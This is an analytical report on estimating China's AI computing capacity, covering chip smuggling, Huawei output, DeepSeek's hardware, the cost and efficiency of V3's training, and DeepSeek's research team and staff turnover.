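Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. Senators from both parties also questioned him about the sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The admission is credible because Huang had commercial reasons not to make it, but it does little to narrow the range of estimates.

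Researchers have also found traces of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Such traces can show which chips a laboratory used, but on their own they are poor evidence of smuggling, because the laboratory might have rented the chips abroad.

### Chip factories and data centres

An analyst can estimate what Chinese factories can make by starting with the number of silicon wafers they process each month. The analyst can then work out how many *dies*, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, fit on a wafer and subtract the defective ones. SemiAnalysis put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. If SMIC devoted all of that capacity to Ascend, the AI chips that Huawei designs, it could make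 tens of millions of dies a year.

Counting only wafers would greatly overstate Huawei's output, because each chip also needs memory. Most leading AI chips use *high-bandwidth memory*, which is difficult to make and, because of export controls, hard for China to buy. Epoch AI therefore counted the memory available to Huawei, including foreign stockpiles, smuggled supplies and a slower Chinese substitute. It estimated that Huawei would produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025.

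Huawei's 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, under 4 per cent of the 23 million that Nvidia produced in the same year. Taking the extremes of Epoch's ranges raises the share to at most 6 per cent. The Institute for Progress, whose figures the Hudson Institute cites, is more pessimistic about Huawei. It expects the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's much faster B300s, or about 1 to 2 per cent of American production. That percentage is not directly comparable with the one based on Epoch's figures, which is a share of Nvidia's output alone.

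The power used by data centres provides another check on chip counts. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment on a building's roof can indicate roughly how much power the building uses. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to assess a site in Inner Mongolia. It estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of power for computing and, based on the chips that Huawei probably installed, about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Some companies disclose their power capacity, so it doesn't have to be estimated. Epoch AI converted the total capacity that OpenAI disclosed for its data centres to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

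The conversion from power to computing depends heavily on the type of chip. The servers in the Supermicro case would need more than 100 megawatts, according to Grunewald, and Epoch rates them at about 141,000 H100-equivalents. They may use less power than Horinger while providing much more computing. The same problem affects an estimate by Nanos and colleagues that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If those chips were as efficient as the Supermicro servers, they could amount to as many as 2 million H100-equivalents. That is above the top of Epoch's range, although Epoch stopped counting at the end of 2025.

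Analysts can also miss whole sites. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because the data include only verified systems and China discloses little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips and train a model across several of them. About 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so a cluster of that size would not stand out. The paper recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of looking for the buildings.

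### How many chips DeepSeek had

Two widely quoted estimates put DeepSeek's stock at about 50,000 chips, but they refer to different chips. The other figures were much smaller, mostly because they were counts of something else.

| Figure | Who gave it | Evidence | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s | DeepSeek, December 2024 | Its own technical paper | Chips used in the final training run of V3 |
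| More than 10,000 A100s | *Financial Times*, cited by CSIS | Press report on purchases up to mid-2022 | Chips that the parent company, High-Flyer, owned |
| About 50,000 H100s | Alexandr Wang, January 2025 | None published | Chips DeepSeek "had", whether owned or rented |
| About 50,000 H100s, H800s and H20s, plus 10,000 A100s | SemiAnalysis, early 2025, cited by CSIS | Anonymous industry sources | Combined stock of High-Flyer and DeepSeek |

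The A100 figure is the least disputed. High-Flyer could buy these chips legally until October 2022, and it spent more than 1.2 billion yuan (about $180 million at the time) on two data centres. Liang said in a 2023 interview that High-Flyer had 1,000 GPUs in 2019. But High-Flyer bought the A100s before DeepSeek existed, and also needed computing power for its trading.

Wang, who then ran the American data company Scale AI, presented his figure as his understanding and published nothing to support it. SemiAnalysis gave a breakdown of 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, and estimated that the two companies had spent $1.63 billion on servers. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, those 50,000 chips come to about 24,500 H100-equivalents, or roughly 27,500 if the A100s are included. That is about half the computing power Wang's figure implies.

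DeepSeek's figure of 2,048 H800s is compatible with SemiAnalysis's figure of 10,000, because the company could have used 2,048 for one run and the rest for experiments or other models. ChinaTalk estimates that Nvidia sold about 116,000 H800s to China in the year when sales were legal, so neither number is implausible.

It is harder to say whether DeepSeek also used H100s. CSIS notes that the company would have had a reason to hide these banned chips, and some Chinese media claimed that it trained R1 on them. V3's design is evidence against H100 use, because many of DeepSeek's techniques are, as the analyst Ben Thompson observed, ideal for chips with a slow interconnect, like the H800. CSIS concludes that DeepSeek probably has many H800s and could have trained V3 on them alone, but that this does not rule out H100s elsewhere in its data centres.

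DeepSeek has since complicated the question by using chips from another manufacturer. When it released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend platform, and Reuters later reported that Ascend chips were used for some of the training. Cunningham notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei did not specify which stage. Pre-training V4 on Ascend chips would be much stronger evidence of their quality than using them for light refinement afterwards.

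### China's share of the world's compute

ChinaTalk's national estimate adds up the compute that Chinese companies obtain from each source. For the less certain sources, ChinaTalk ran a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which draws a random value for each unknown quantity, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times to find the likely range.

| Source of compute | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
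|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Nick Corvino, another ChinaTalk writer, separately estimated the compute China would need to train its models and serve their users, and also got about 2.8 million. This agreement is more persuasive than the one between the smuggling estimates because the two calculations use different evidence. ChinaTalk still claims only that its total is accurate to within a factor of ten.

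ChinaTalk's median estimate for China equals 14 per cent of a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, and its range equals 9 to 24 per cent. Epoch AI's shares are lower. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. In October 2026 its *Geopolitics of AI* put the share of chips that had ended up in China since 2022 at about 10 per cent, based on customs records and including chips that China makes itself.

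The estimates differ mostly in which chips they include. The 5 per cent covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies bought, and leaves out smuggled and rented ones. ChinaTalk's numbers for the same categories come to about 6 per cent. Adding smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese chipmakers raises this to 9 per cent, close to Epoch's customs figure. Including the chips abroad raises it to 14 per cent.

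The American share depends less on the definition. Epoch estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, and that 72 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

China's share could soon change. In December 2025 the United States began to allow sales to China of the H200, a faster chip than the H20, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had reached the mainland by November 2026. That month the Commerce Department issued a rule against renting American compute to Chinese AI developers in overseas data centres. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* calculates that strictly enforcing the controls on renting and smuggling and withdrawing the H200 licences would give the United States 12 times as much compute as Chinese firms could use in 2027, instead of 6 times.

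### Mistakes that recur

The simplest mistake analysts make is adding up chips of different types. Huawei will produce a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, but their total computing power will be less than 4 per cent of that of Nvidia's chips. It is easy to make the same mistake with the two figures of 50,000 chips for DeepSeek.

Rented chips are easy to count twice. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, so an analyst who adds OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents to those companies' stocks counts many chips twice. National totals have the same problem. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses a cluster in Malaysia that it developed with Oracle. Those chips count as American in a table of owners but as Chinese in ChinaTalk's table, which covers what Chinese companies can use. Both methods are reasonable, but adding the two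 tables together would count the same chips twice.

Leaving out compute abroad causes the opposite error. This compute makes up more than a third of ChinaTalk's total and is the part ChinaTalk finds hardest to estimate. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use it for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That doubt seems overstated, since a laboratory can copy its data to the foreign site and run the whole job there. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

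Finally, an installed chip may not be working, or may run well below its rated speed. ChinaTalk did not subtract chips that have burnt out. Nvidia does not service smuggled clusters, and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. Huawei's chips probably fall further short of their specifications than Nvidia's do, because Huawei's software is less mature. Some data centres are also idle because they lack customers.

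### What a count does well

Despite these problems, analysts can check a count in ways that they cannot check an opinion about a laboratory's talent. Grunewald gives an example from the Supermicro case, in which a Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts, and all the data centres in Thailand together have only a few hundred. The company therefore probably did not install all the servers there, regardless of its paperwork. Two analysts who use the same unit and agree on what to include can also find exactly where their counts differ, as with the estimates of 5 and 14 per cent.

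A laboratory's stock of hardware changes more slowly than its methods, because it takes time to buy chips and build data centers for them. So Epoch AI can already project that Horinger will grow to about 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. But a chip count from a year ago is still badly out of date, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch's *AI chips*.

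A chip count is most useful for setting an upper limit. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the time available gives the largest training run a laboratory could complete, however good its engineers are. The analyst has to count every chip the laboratory can use, including rented and smuggled ones, because missing any would make the limit too low.

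## Working out what a given number of chips can train

Knowing the largest run a laboratory could complete is more useful once an analyst also knows how much arithmetic a particular model needs. For language models, a short formula gives a good approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per token for each parameter the model uses. To process a token, the model multiplies each of these parameters by a number that represents the text and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. The training algorithm then works backwards through the model to trace the error to its sources and to work out how to change each parameter. Each of these tasks takes about two more operations per parameter.

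*Active parameters* are the ones the model uses for a given token. A *dense* model uses all its parameters for every token. V3 is a *mixture of experts*, so much of it consists of small sub-networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that each token goes to one sub-network that all tokens share and to eight of 256 others. As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. An analyst who put the total into the formula would overestimate the training compute eighteenfold.

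The last term is the length of the training text, which was 14.8 trillion tokens for V3. Multiplying 6 by 37 billion and by 14.8 trillion gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of 10^26.

The formula covers only pre-training. That hardly matters for V3, because pre-training took 96 per cent of its GPU-hours. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* says the share was usually 90 to 99 per cent when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers have since relied more on computer-generated training data, training for reasoning and *distillation* (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). For a recent reasoning model, the formula therefore gives only the minimum computing power needed for training.

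### How hard the chips worked

DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours for all of V3's training, or about 10 billion seconds on one chip. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by that time gives 327 trillion operations per second for each chip. The H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for training, is about 989 trillion. The chips therefore achieved 33 per cent of their peak, a share known as *utilisation*. They fall short because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

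Zhao and colleagues report a utilisation of 38.9 per cent rather than 33 per cent because they count hours and operations differently. The 33 per cent is based on 2.788 million hours, which include 124,000 hours of work after pre-training. Leaving those out raises utilisation to about 35 per cent. The formula also ignores *attention*, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. Including attention raises V3's operations per token from 222 billion to 250 billion, which brings utilisation to 39 per cent. Another convention also counts comparisons with later tokens, which the model never uses, and gives 43.7 per cent.

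This agreement makes DeepSeek's account more credible. Anyone can check the number of parameters in the published weights, but outsiders must rely on DeepSeek's own reports for the number of tokens and GPU-hours. If the company had used far more hours than it reported, it would also have had to misreport its training speed to keep the figures consistent.

A chip's utilisation depends on which peak speed it is measured against. An H800 can in theory do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and DeepSeek used 8 bits for most of the heavy multiplication while keeping attention and some other steps at higher precision. Its utilisation of 33 per cent against the 16-bit peak becomes about 17 per cent against the 8-bit peak, for the same work in the same time. H100-equivalents use 8-bit speeds, so an analyst who multiplied them by 33 per cent would expect twice as much training as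 DeepSeek managed.

Using 8-bit arithmetic also took engineering skill. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that in one test, the H800's method of adding 8-bit products produced errors of nearly 2 per cent. DeepSeek's engineers fixed this by moving partial sums to a more precise part of the chip at short intervals. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of a 16-bit version's. Another team with the same chips but without this technique would have trained more slowly.

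### Why the model could not settle the chip count

V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours take 57 days on 2,048 H800 chips, and would take 12 days on 10,000 and a little over two days on 50,000. The shorter times assume that larger clusters work as efficiently as the smallest one, which is optimistic because more chips bring more breakdowns and more data to exchange. The 50,000 chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate would need about five days, because many of them are slower H20s.

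V3 was compatible with every serious estimate of how many chips DeepSeek had. A finished model shows only the minimum compute its developer must have had. Even 500 H800s could have trained V3 in under eight months, if they had enough memory to hold it.

The size of V3's training run does not show how large a run DeepSeek could have attempted. At the same speed per chip, 50,000 H800s working for 57 days would have performed about 8 × 10^25 operations, 24 times as many as V3 needed. Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that DeepSeek wanted a bigger cluster. They report that its network design could connect up to 16,384 chips, but the company installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". DeepSeek may have had other clusters.

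### What $5.576 million paid for

The best-known figure about V3 is its training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The company used its own cluster, so this is an estimate of what the same chip time would have cost to rent.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
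| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's figure for the cost of training leaves out salaries, data and the price of the equipment. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the network costs $4,390 per connection, so connecting 2,048 chips would cost about $9 million, more than the whole training bill. SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.63 billion for servers is almost 300 times DeepSeek's figure, but the two are compatible because SemiAnalysis estimated the price of owning all the chips, while DeepSeek reported the price of renting some of them for two months.

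The earlier trial runs, also left out, can take a lot of computing. To test 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained a model about the size of V3's predecessor, V2, on roughly a trillion tokens and compared it with a 16-bit version. At V2's 155 billion operations per token, each run would have taken about 4 per cent as much arithmetic as V3's pre-training. The excluded research also covered many other techniques.

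The post-training figure of 5,000 hours does not include the development of the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning by distillation. A developer without a stronger model to learn from could not have reproduced V3's post-training for $10,000.

### The comparison with Llama

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a natural comparison for V3 because Meta also published its weights. It is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, so the formula gives it eleven times as many operations per token as V3. Zhao and colleagues, who include the operations for attention, count 2,448 billion per token for Llama and 250 billion for V3, a ratio of just under ten. If both models were trained on the same number of tokens, their total pre-training compute differed by the same ratio. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) puts the number of chips for V3's run at about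 an eighth of the number for Llama's.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 outperformed every other open-weight model, including Llama, which was released the same year and used about ten times as much training compute. An analyst who had taken Llama's compute as the minimum for a model of that quality would have badly overestimated how many chips DeepSeek needed.

The comparison is less informative about DeepSeek's skill, because Llama may have been trained unusually inefficiently. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argued that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 are widely seen as models that used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. Comparing V3 with Llama also cannot show whether DeepSeek was more efficient than OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither published how much compute it used to train the models that V3 matched.

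A tenfold saving in arithmetic also does not always produce a tenfold saving in chip time. In a mixture-of-experts model, chips have to send tokens to one another, and without DeepSeek's scheduling this communication would have taken about as long as the calculation. An analyst therefore cannot assume that another laboratory would get the full saving by copying the architecture alone.

### How fast the required compute falls

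*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a given amount of compute can produce. It rises as researchers find better model designs, data and training methods. The threefold annual improvement that CSIS cited is an older estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate at about sixfold a year.

They started by combining 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability rises with the logarithm of its training compute:

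capability = *k* × log(compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much it helps to add compute, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. To find *k*, the researchers looked at families of Llama models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes. They could then calculate how quickly *b* had risen among leading models, and how much compute that rise had saved.

The result depends heavily on which family supplies *k*.

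| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Annual efficiency gain, most capable models | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the estimate based on LLaMA 3.1 but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their central estimate rose to ninefold when they looked at the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models. The sixfold figure is therefore a reasonable middle value, but the range of 1 to 50 means nobody has measured the rate precisely.

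Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used a more direct method, training small models with public data and designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 and comparing the results. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or a little less than twice as efficient each year.

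The small scale of the experiment probably explains part of the difference from the sixfold estimate. Patel and Han stopped at 10^19 FLOP, several hundred thousand times less than V3 used. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements, such as mixture of experts, help little in small runs but much more in large ones. Even so, the finding about data is useful to anyone estimating a rival's capacity, because a better collection of text doesn't appear in customs records.

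Anthropic gave unusually direct evidence in December 2026, when Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute and that better algorithms accounted for much of the recent progress, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes post-training. But it covers only "most" models, and a commenter on that post pointed out that the largest ones may have used more.

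McCandlish used the figures to argue that regulators should apply their rules to models trained with 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold Anthropic had earlier supported. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, so the disclosure does not look self-serving, although outsiders cannot check it. The disclosure also affects estimates of China's capacity, because an analyst who overestimates what American laboratories use will also overestimate what a Chinese laboratory needs to match them. At V3's speed, 50,000 H800s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten weeks.

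OpenAI's data suggest that progress sped up in 2026, but they do not separate the effect of algorithms from other causes. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) studied 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They tracked *pre-training loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

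More compute also lowers loss, so this does not mean that efficiency grew seven times as fast. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and then applied two years of accumulated research and extra compute within a few months. That would produce the same bend in the curve without any sudden improvement in research. Kaplan adds that pre-training loss misses progress from reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for good answers.

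### Which uncertainty matters most

To estimate what DeepSeek could train, an analyst who had not read its papers would have to multiply the number of chips, the share of them that the company will commit to one run, their utilisation, and the improvement in efficiency since the last model whose compute is known. The errors in these numbers would multiply too.

| Factor | Low | High | High divided by low |
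|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, in H100-equivalents | 5,000 | 50,000 | 10 |
| Share used for one run | 4% | 41% | 10 |
| Utilisation, against the 16-bit peak | 17% | 44% | 2.6 |
| Efficiency gain over one year | 4× | 20× | 5 |
| Efficiency gain over two years | 16× | 400× | 25 |

The low chip count adds the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek reported to High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s, and the high count is Alexandr Wang's figure. Each share is 2,048 chips as a proportion of that stock. The low utilisation is half of DeepSeek's 33 per cent, to allow for a less skilled team, and the efficiency gains are the central estimates in the table from Ho and colleagues.

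For a forecast one year ahead, the largest uncertainties are the number of chips and the share used for one run. Errors in the efficiency rate compound, so they matter more than either of these by the second year and more than both combined by the third. Utilisation matters least. Using the full range of 1 to 50 from Ho and colleagues would make efficiency the largest uncertainty from the start.

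The share usually gets too little attention. If DeepSeek and High-Flyer had the chips that SemiAnalysis described, including the A100s, training V3 took about 1 per cent of the computing time those chips could provide in a year. Even with the low count in the table, it took only about 6 per cent. An analyst could not have learned from better customs data how the company divided the rest among experiments, other models, trading and serving users.

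An error in estimated compute also affects the capability estimate less than it appears to, because capability rises only with the logarithm of compute. With the average *k* of 0.168 from Ho and colleagues, ten times as much compute adds 0.39 points on their scale. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, so a tenfold error in the chip count would shift the estimate by about eight months of progress. The shift would be ten months with the highest value of *k* and six with the lowest. These figures apply to a single training run by a laboratory that already has the best methods, but compute also affects how quickly a laboratory finds such methods.

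### Why a shortage can matter later

DeepSeek needed few chips for V3's final run, but a laboratory also needs chips to find out what to put into that run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, treats software progress as the product of two things, researchers' work and the compute for their experiments. In one version of this model, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt, progress is proportional to

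labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With these numbers, a laboratory with a quarter of its rival's research compute and the same labour would progress 54 per cent as fast. It would need about three times as much labour as its rival to keep up. The exponents are assumptions, but the model shows how efficiency can depend on hardware. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also assume that investment in compute feeds algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute would hold back AI capabilities both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress.

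A laboratory with few chips can save compute by testing ideas on small models first. DeepSeek did this with V3, then made small adjustments at large scale and combined everything in a single full run. But small tests can fail to reveal the improvements that Davidson describes, which help only in large runs. The laboratory can also copy methods that others publish, though this helps less when the leading laboratories keep their discoveries secret.

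Reasoning models make a chip shortage more serious. In reinforcement learning, a model has to write many answers so that the training algorithm can reward the good ones. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of producing these answers a critical bottleneck. They calculate that V3's theoretical limit is 67 tokens a second for each request on chips connected by an ordinary fast network, and about 1,200 on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a system that links 72 newer chips much more closely. Nobody has tested the higher figure, but it suggests that a laboratory confined to older equipment could fall further behind in reinforcement learning than in pre-training.

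The same equipment also has to serve users, whose demand grows with a model's success. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At V3's speed and DeepSeek's assumed rental price, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $170 million, less than 2 per cent of that quarter's spending, so a single run can be a small part of a leading company's needs. A Chinese laboratory could therefore afford the chips to train a comparable model but not those needed to run the experiments that lead to the next one, or to serve the customers who would fund it.

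## Judging a laboratory's team, management and research culture

By the second year of a forecast, how fast a laboratory improves its methods matters more than how many chips it has, and this depends largely on its people. Outsiders have to judge them from papers, job advertisements, company registers, interviews and press reports. Some of this evidence is easy to fake. Any founder can tell a journalist that his researchers choose their own projects, but a company that publishes a new method with working code must employ people who understand it. For DeepSeek, there is usable evidence on seven organizational indicators: the core team, management, funding, engineering skill, original methods, frankness about failure and freedom from political interference.

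### The core team

A team that stays together remembers which ideas failed and where its training software tends to break, and people rarely write much of this down. Outsiders can get a rough measure of continuity from the author lists on a laboratory's papers. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, compared the lists on five papers that DeepSeek published between January 2024 and January 2025. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for all 223 people listed and reconstructed their careers from the institutions given on their publications. OpenAlex had profiles for 211 and affiliations for 201.

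Of those 201 people, 111 (55.2 per cent) had never had an affiliation outside China. Forty-nine had an American affiliation at some point, 31 of them for a single year. Zegart and Johnston concluded that China can now train leading AI researchers without sending them abroad. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published their update, which added the papers on V3.2 and V4 and covers 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 per cent) had worked only in China.

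The first study found 31 people who were authors on all five papers, and called them the Key Team. They made up 14 per cent of all authors, but the team could not have had more than 39 members, because one of the papers, on a model for writing code, had only 39 authors. Four-fifths of the people who built the code model also worked on the other four papers, which suggests strong continuity. An engineer who spent 2024 keeping the training cluster running and did not work on the code model would be missing from the Key Team, however important the work. Zegart and Johnston also treated the five papers as everything DeepSeek had published, which leaves out DeepSeekMath, the source of R1's training algorithm.

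Many journalists had attributed DeepSeek's success to talented, very young staff. In *DeepSeek's CEO came out of nowhere to challenge Jensen Huang*, for example, Burleigh (2025) credited new hires from Generation Z. Zegart and Johnston thought DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than that, and compared their citations with those of the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1 model. A researcher's *h-index* in the table is the largest number *h* such that *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each.

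| Group | Mean citations | Median citations | Median h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All DeepSeek authors | 1,059 | 249 | 7 |
| DeepSeek's Key Team | 1,554 | 501 | 10 |
| OpenAI's o1 authors | 4,403 | 338 | 6 |

The typical DeepSeek author had fewer citations than the typical o1 author. Only members of DeepSeek's Key Team typically had more, but Zegart and Johnston selected them for having worked on five papers, then compared them with everyone on OpenAI's list, including newcomers. It would have been fairer to compare them with OpenAI staff who had worked on several models. The lists also include people who are not researchers. Of V3's 197 authors, 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business or compliance.

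Citations are a weak measure of the skills that mattered at DeepSeek, because engineers who keep thousands of chips working together may publish very little. Citations also rise after a success. Zegart and Johnston collected their data in February 2025, so their counts include citations of DeepSeek's own papers, which added the most to the totals of people named on all five. By the 2026 update, the median count for all authors had risen from 249 to 681. The update's summary attributes this partly to the attention that DeepSeek's 2025 work received. An analyst using citations to predict success should count only those that researchers received before they joined.

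### Errors in the Hoover data

Matching researchers by name is risky, especially for Chinese researchers, because many different Chinese names are spelled the same in Latin letters. Zegart and Johnston's list of American affiliations includes Pfizer, a cancer centre in Houston and Boston Children's Hospital, the last listed as one author's current employer. The study says Liang Wenfeng moved repeatedly between China and the United States. But Exovera's (2025) profile of DeepSeek reports that both his degrees are from Zhejiang University, and he has run businesses in China since at least 2015. Zegart and Johnston also name Wang Bingxuan among the researchers who stayed in the United States, although he was a member of DeepSeek's Key Team and later joined the Chinese company Tencent.

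These mistakes probably inflate the citation counts and may make the share of authors trained only in China too low. If OpenAlex merges the records of a young engineer in Hangzhou and a doctor in Boston, the engineer gains a foreign career, extra papers and extra citations. The average DeepSeek author supposedly had 61 publications, which is hard to believe of a group that includes recent graduates and data labellers. Splitting one person's record in two would have the opposite effect, but the hospitals and drug companies suggest that merging was common.

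The two reports are also inconsistent. The first gives the Key Team's median citations in 2025 as 501, while the update puts the figure a year earlier at roughly 700. The Key Team in the update is 31 people who appear on all seven papers. Since the seven papers include the original five, they must be the same 31 people. In the first report, 14 of the 28 with known histories had worked only in China, but in the update the number is ten. At least four people would have had to acquire a foreign affiliation within about a year while working for a Chinese company, so a change in the database is more likely.

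The claim that all 31 remained may also be wrong, because Luo Fuli, one of the original 31, does not appear to be in the author list of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). If Luo is missing from it, either the count or the matching is wrong.

The main finding about education is more reliable than the finding about experience. The update has no affiliations for 85 of its 356 authors, or 24 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the first study. Depending on where those 85 worked, the share with purely Chinese careers could be from 41 to 65 per cent. Even at 41 per cent, the laboratory could recruit a large part of its staff without relying on foreign universities.

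### Who has left

Author lists can lag behind departures, because a company may credit people for work they did before they left. 冯 (2026), in *DeepSeek无人创业*, names four researchers who moved to other companies between November 2025 and April 2026. Luo Fuli left to run an AI laboratory at the phone maker Xiaomi, Wang Bingxuan joined Tencent, Ruan Chong joined a self-driving company and Guo Daya joined ByteDance. All four belonged to the Key Team, so it lost at least 13 per cent of its members. Guo was a core contributor to both the code model and R1, so the loss is larger than a head count suggests.

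Turnover was lower across the whole company. TechNode (2026) reports that the V4 paper marks 10 of its nearly 300 authors as having left, though this count leaves out anyone who left before contributing to V4. 冯 considers DeepSeek's turnover fairly low. Other Chinese companies lost many people in the same period. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main AI research team in a year, and that the best-paid specialists in China earned up to 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) annually. Without knowing the size of ByteDance's team, an analyst cannot tell whether it lost a larger share than DeepSeek did.

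News of departures from DeepSeek has become rare since its first funding round, which may reflect financial incentives more than how staff feel. Important and long-serving employees now hold share options in a company worth more than 500 billion yuan. 冯 also reports that Liang told investors early in 2026 that team stability was his biggest risk and that he would not compromise on it. Investors who have or want a stake in DeepSeek have good reason not to help its researchers start rival companies.

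Where departing researchers go matters for a national estimate. Three of the four researchers joined other large Chinese technology companies that develop AI models, and they took their knowledge of DeepSeek's methods with them. Their departure may have weakened DeepSeek while strengthening Chinese AI as a whole. An analyst who measured China's capacity by staff turnover at one company could therefore mistake a gain for a loss.

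### Management

If Hymans is right that scientists work best when leaders respect their judgement, an analyst should find out who chooses the projects and who can overrule the experts. Most of what outsiders know about how DeepSeek makes these decisions comes from two interviews with Liang. 暗涌Waves published his first public interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer*, in May 2023 and interviewed him again in 2024, after DeepSeek released its V2 model.

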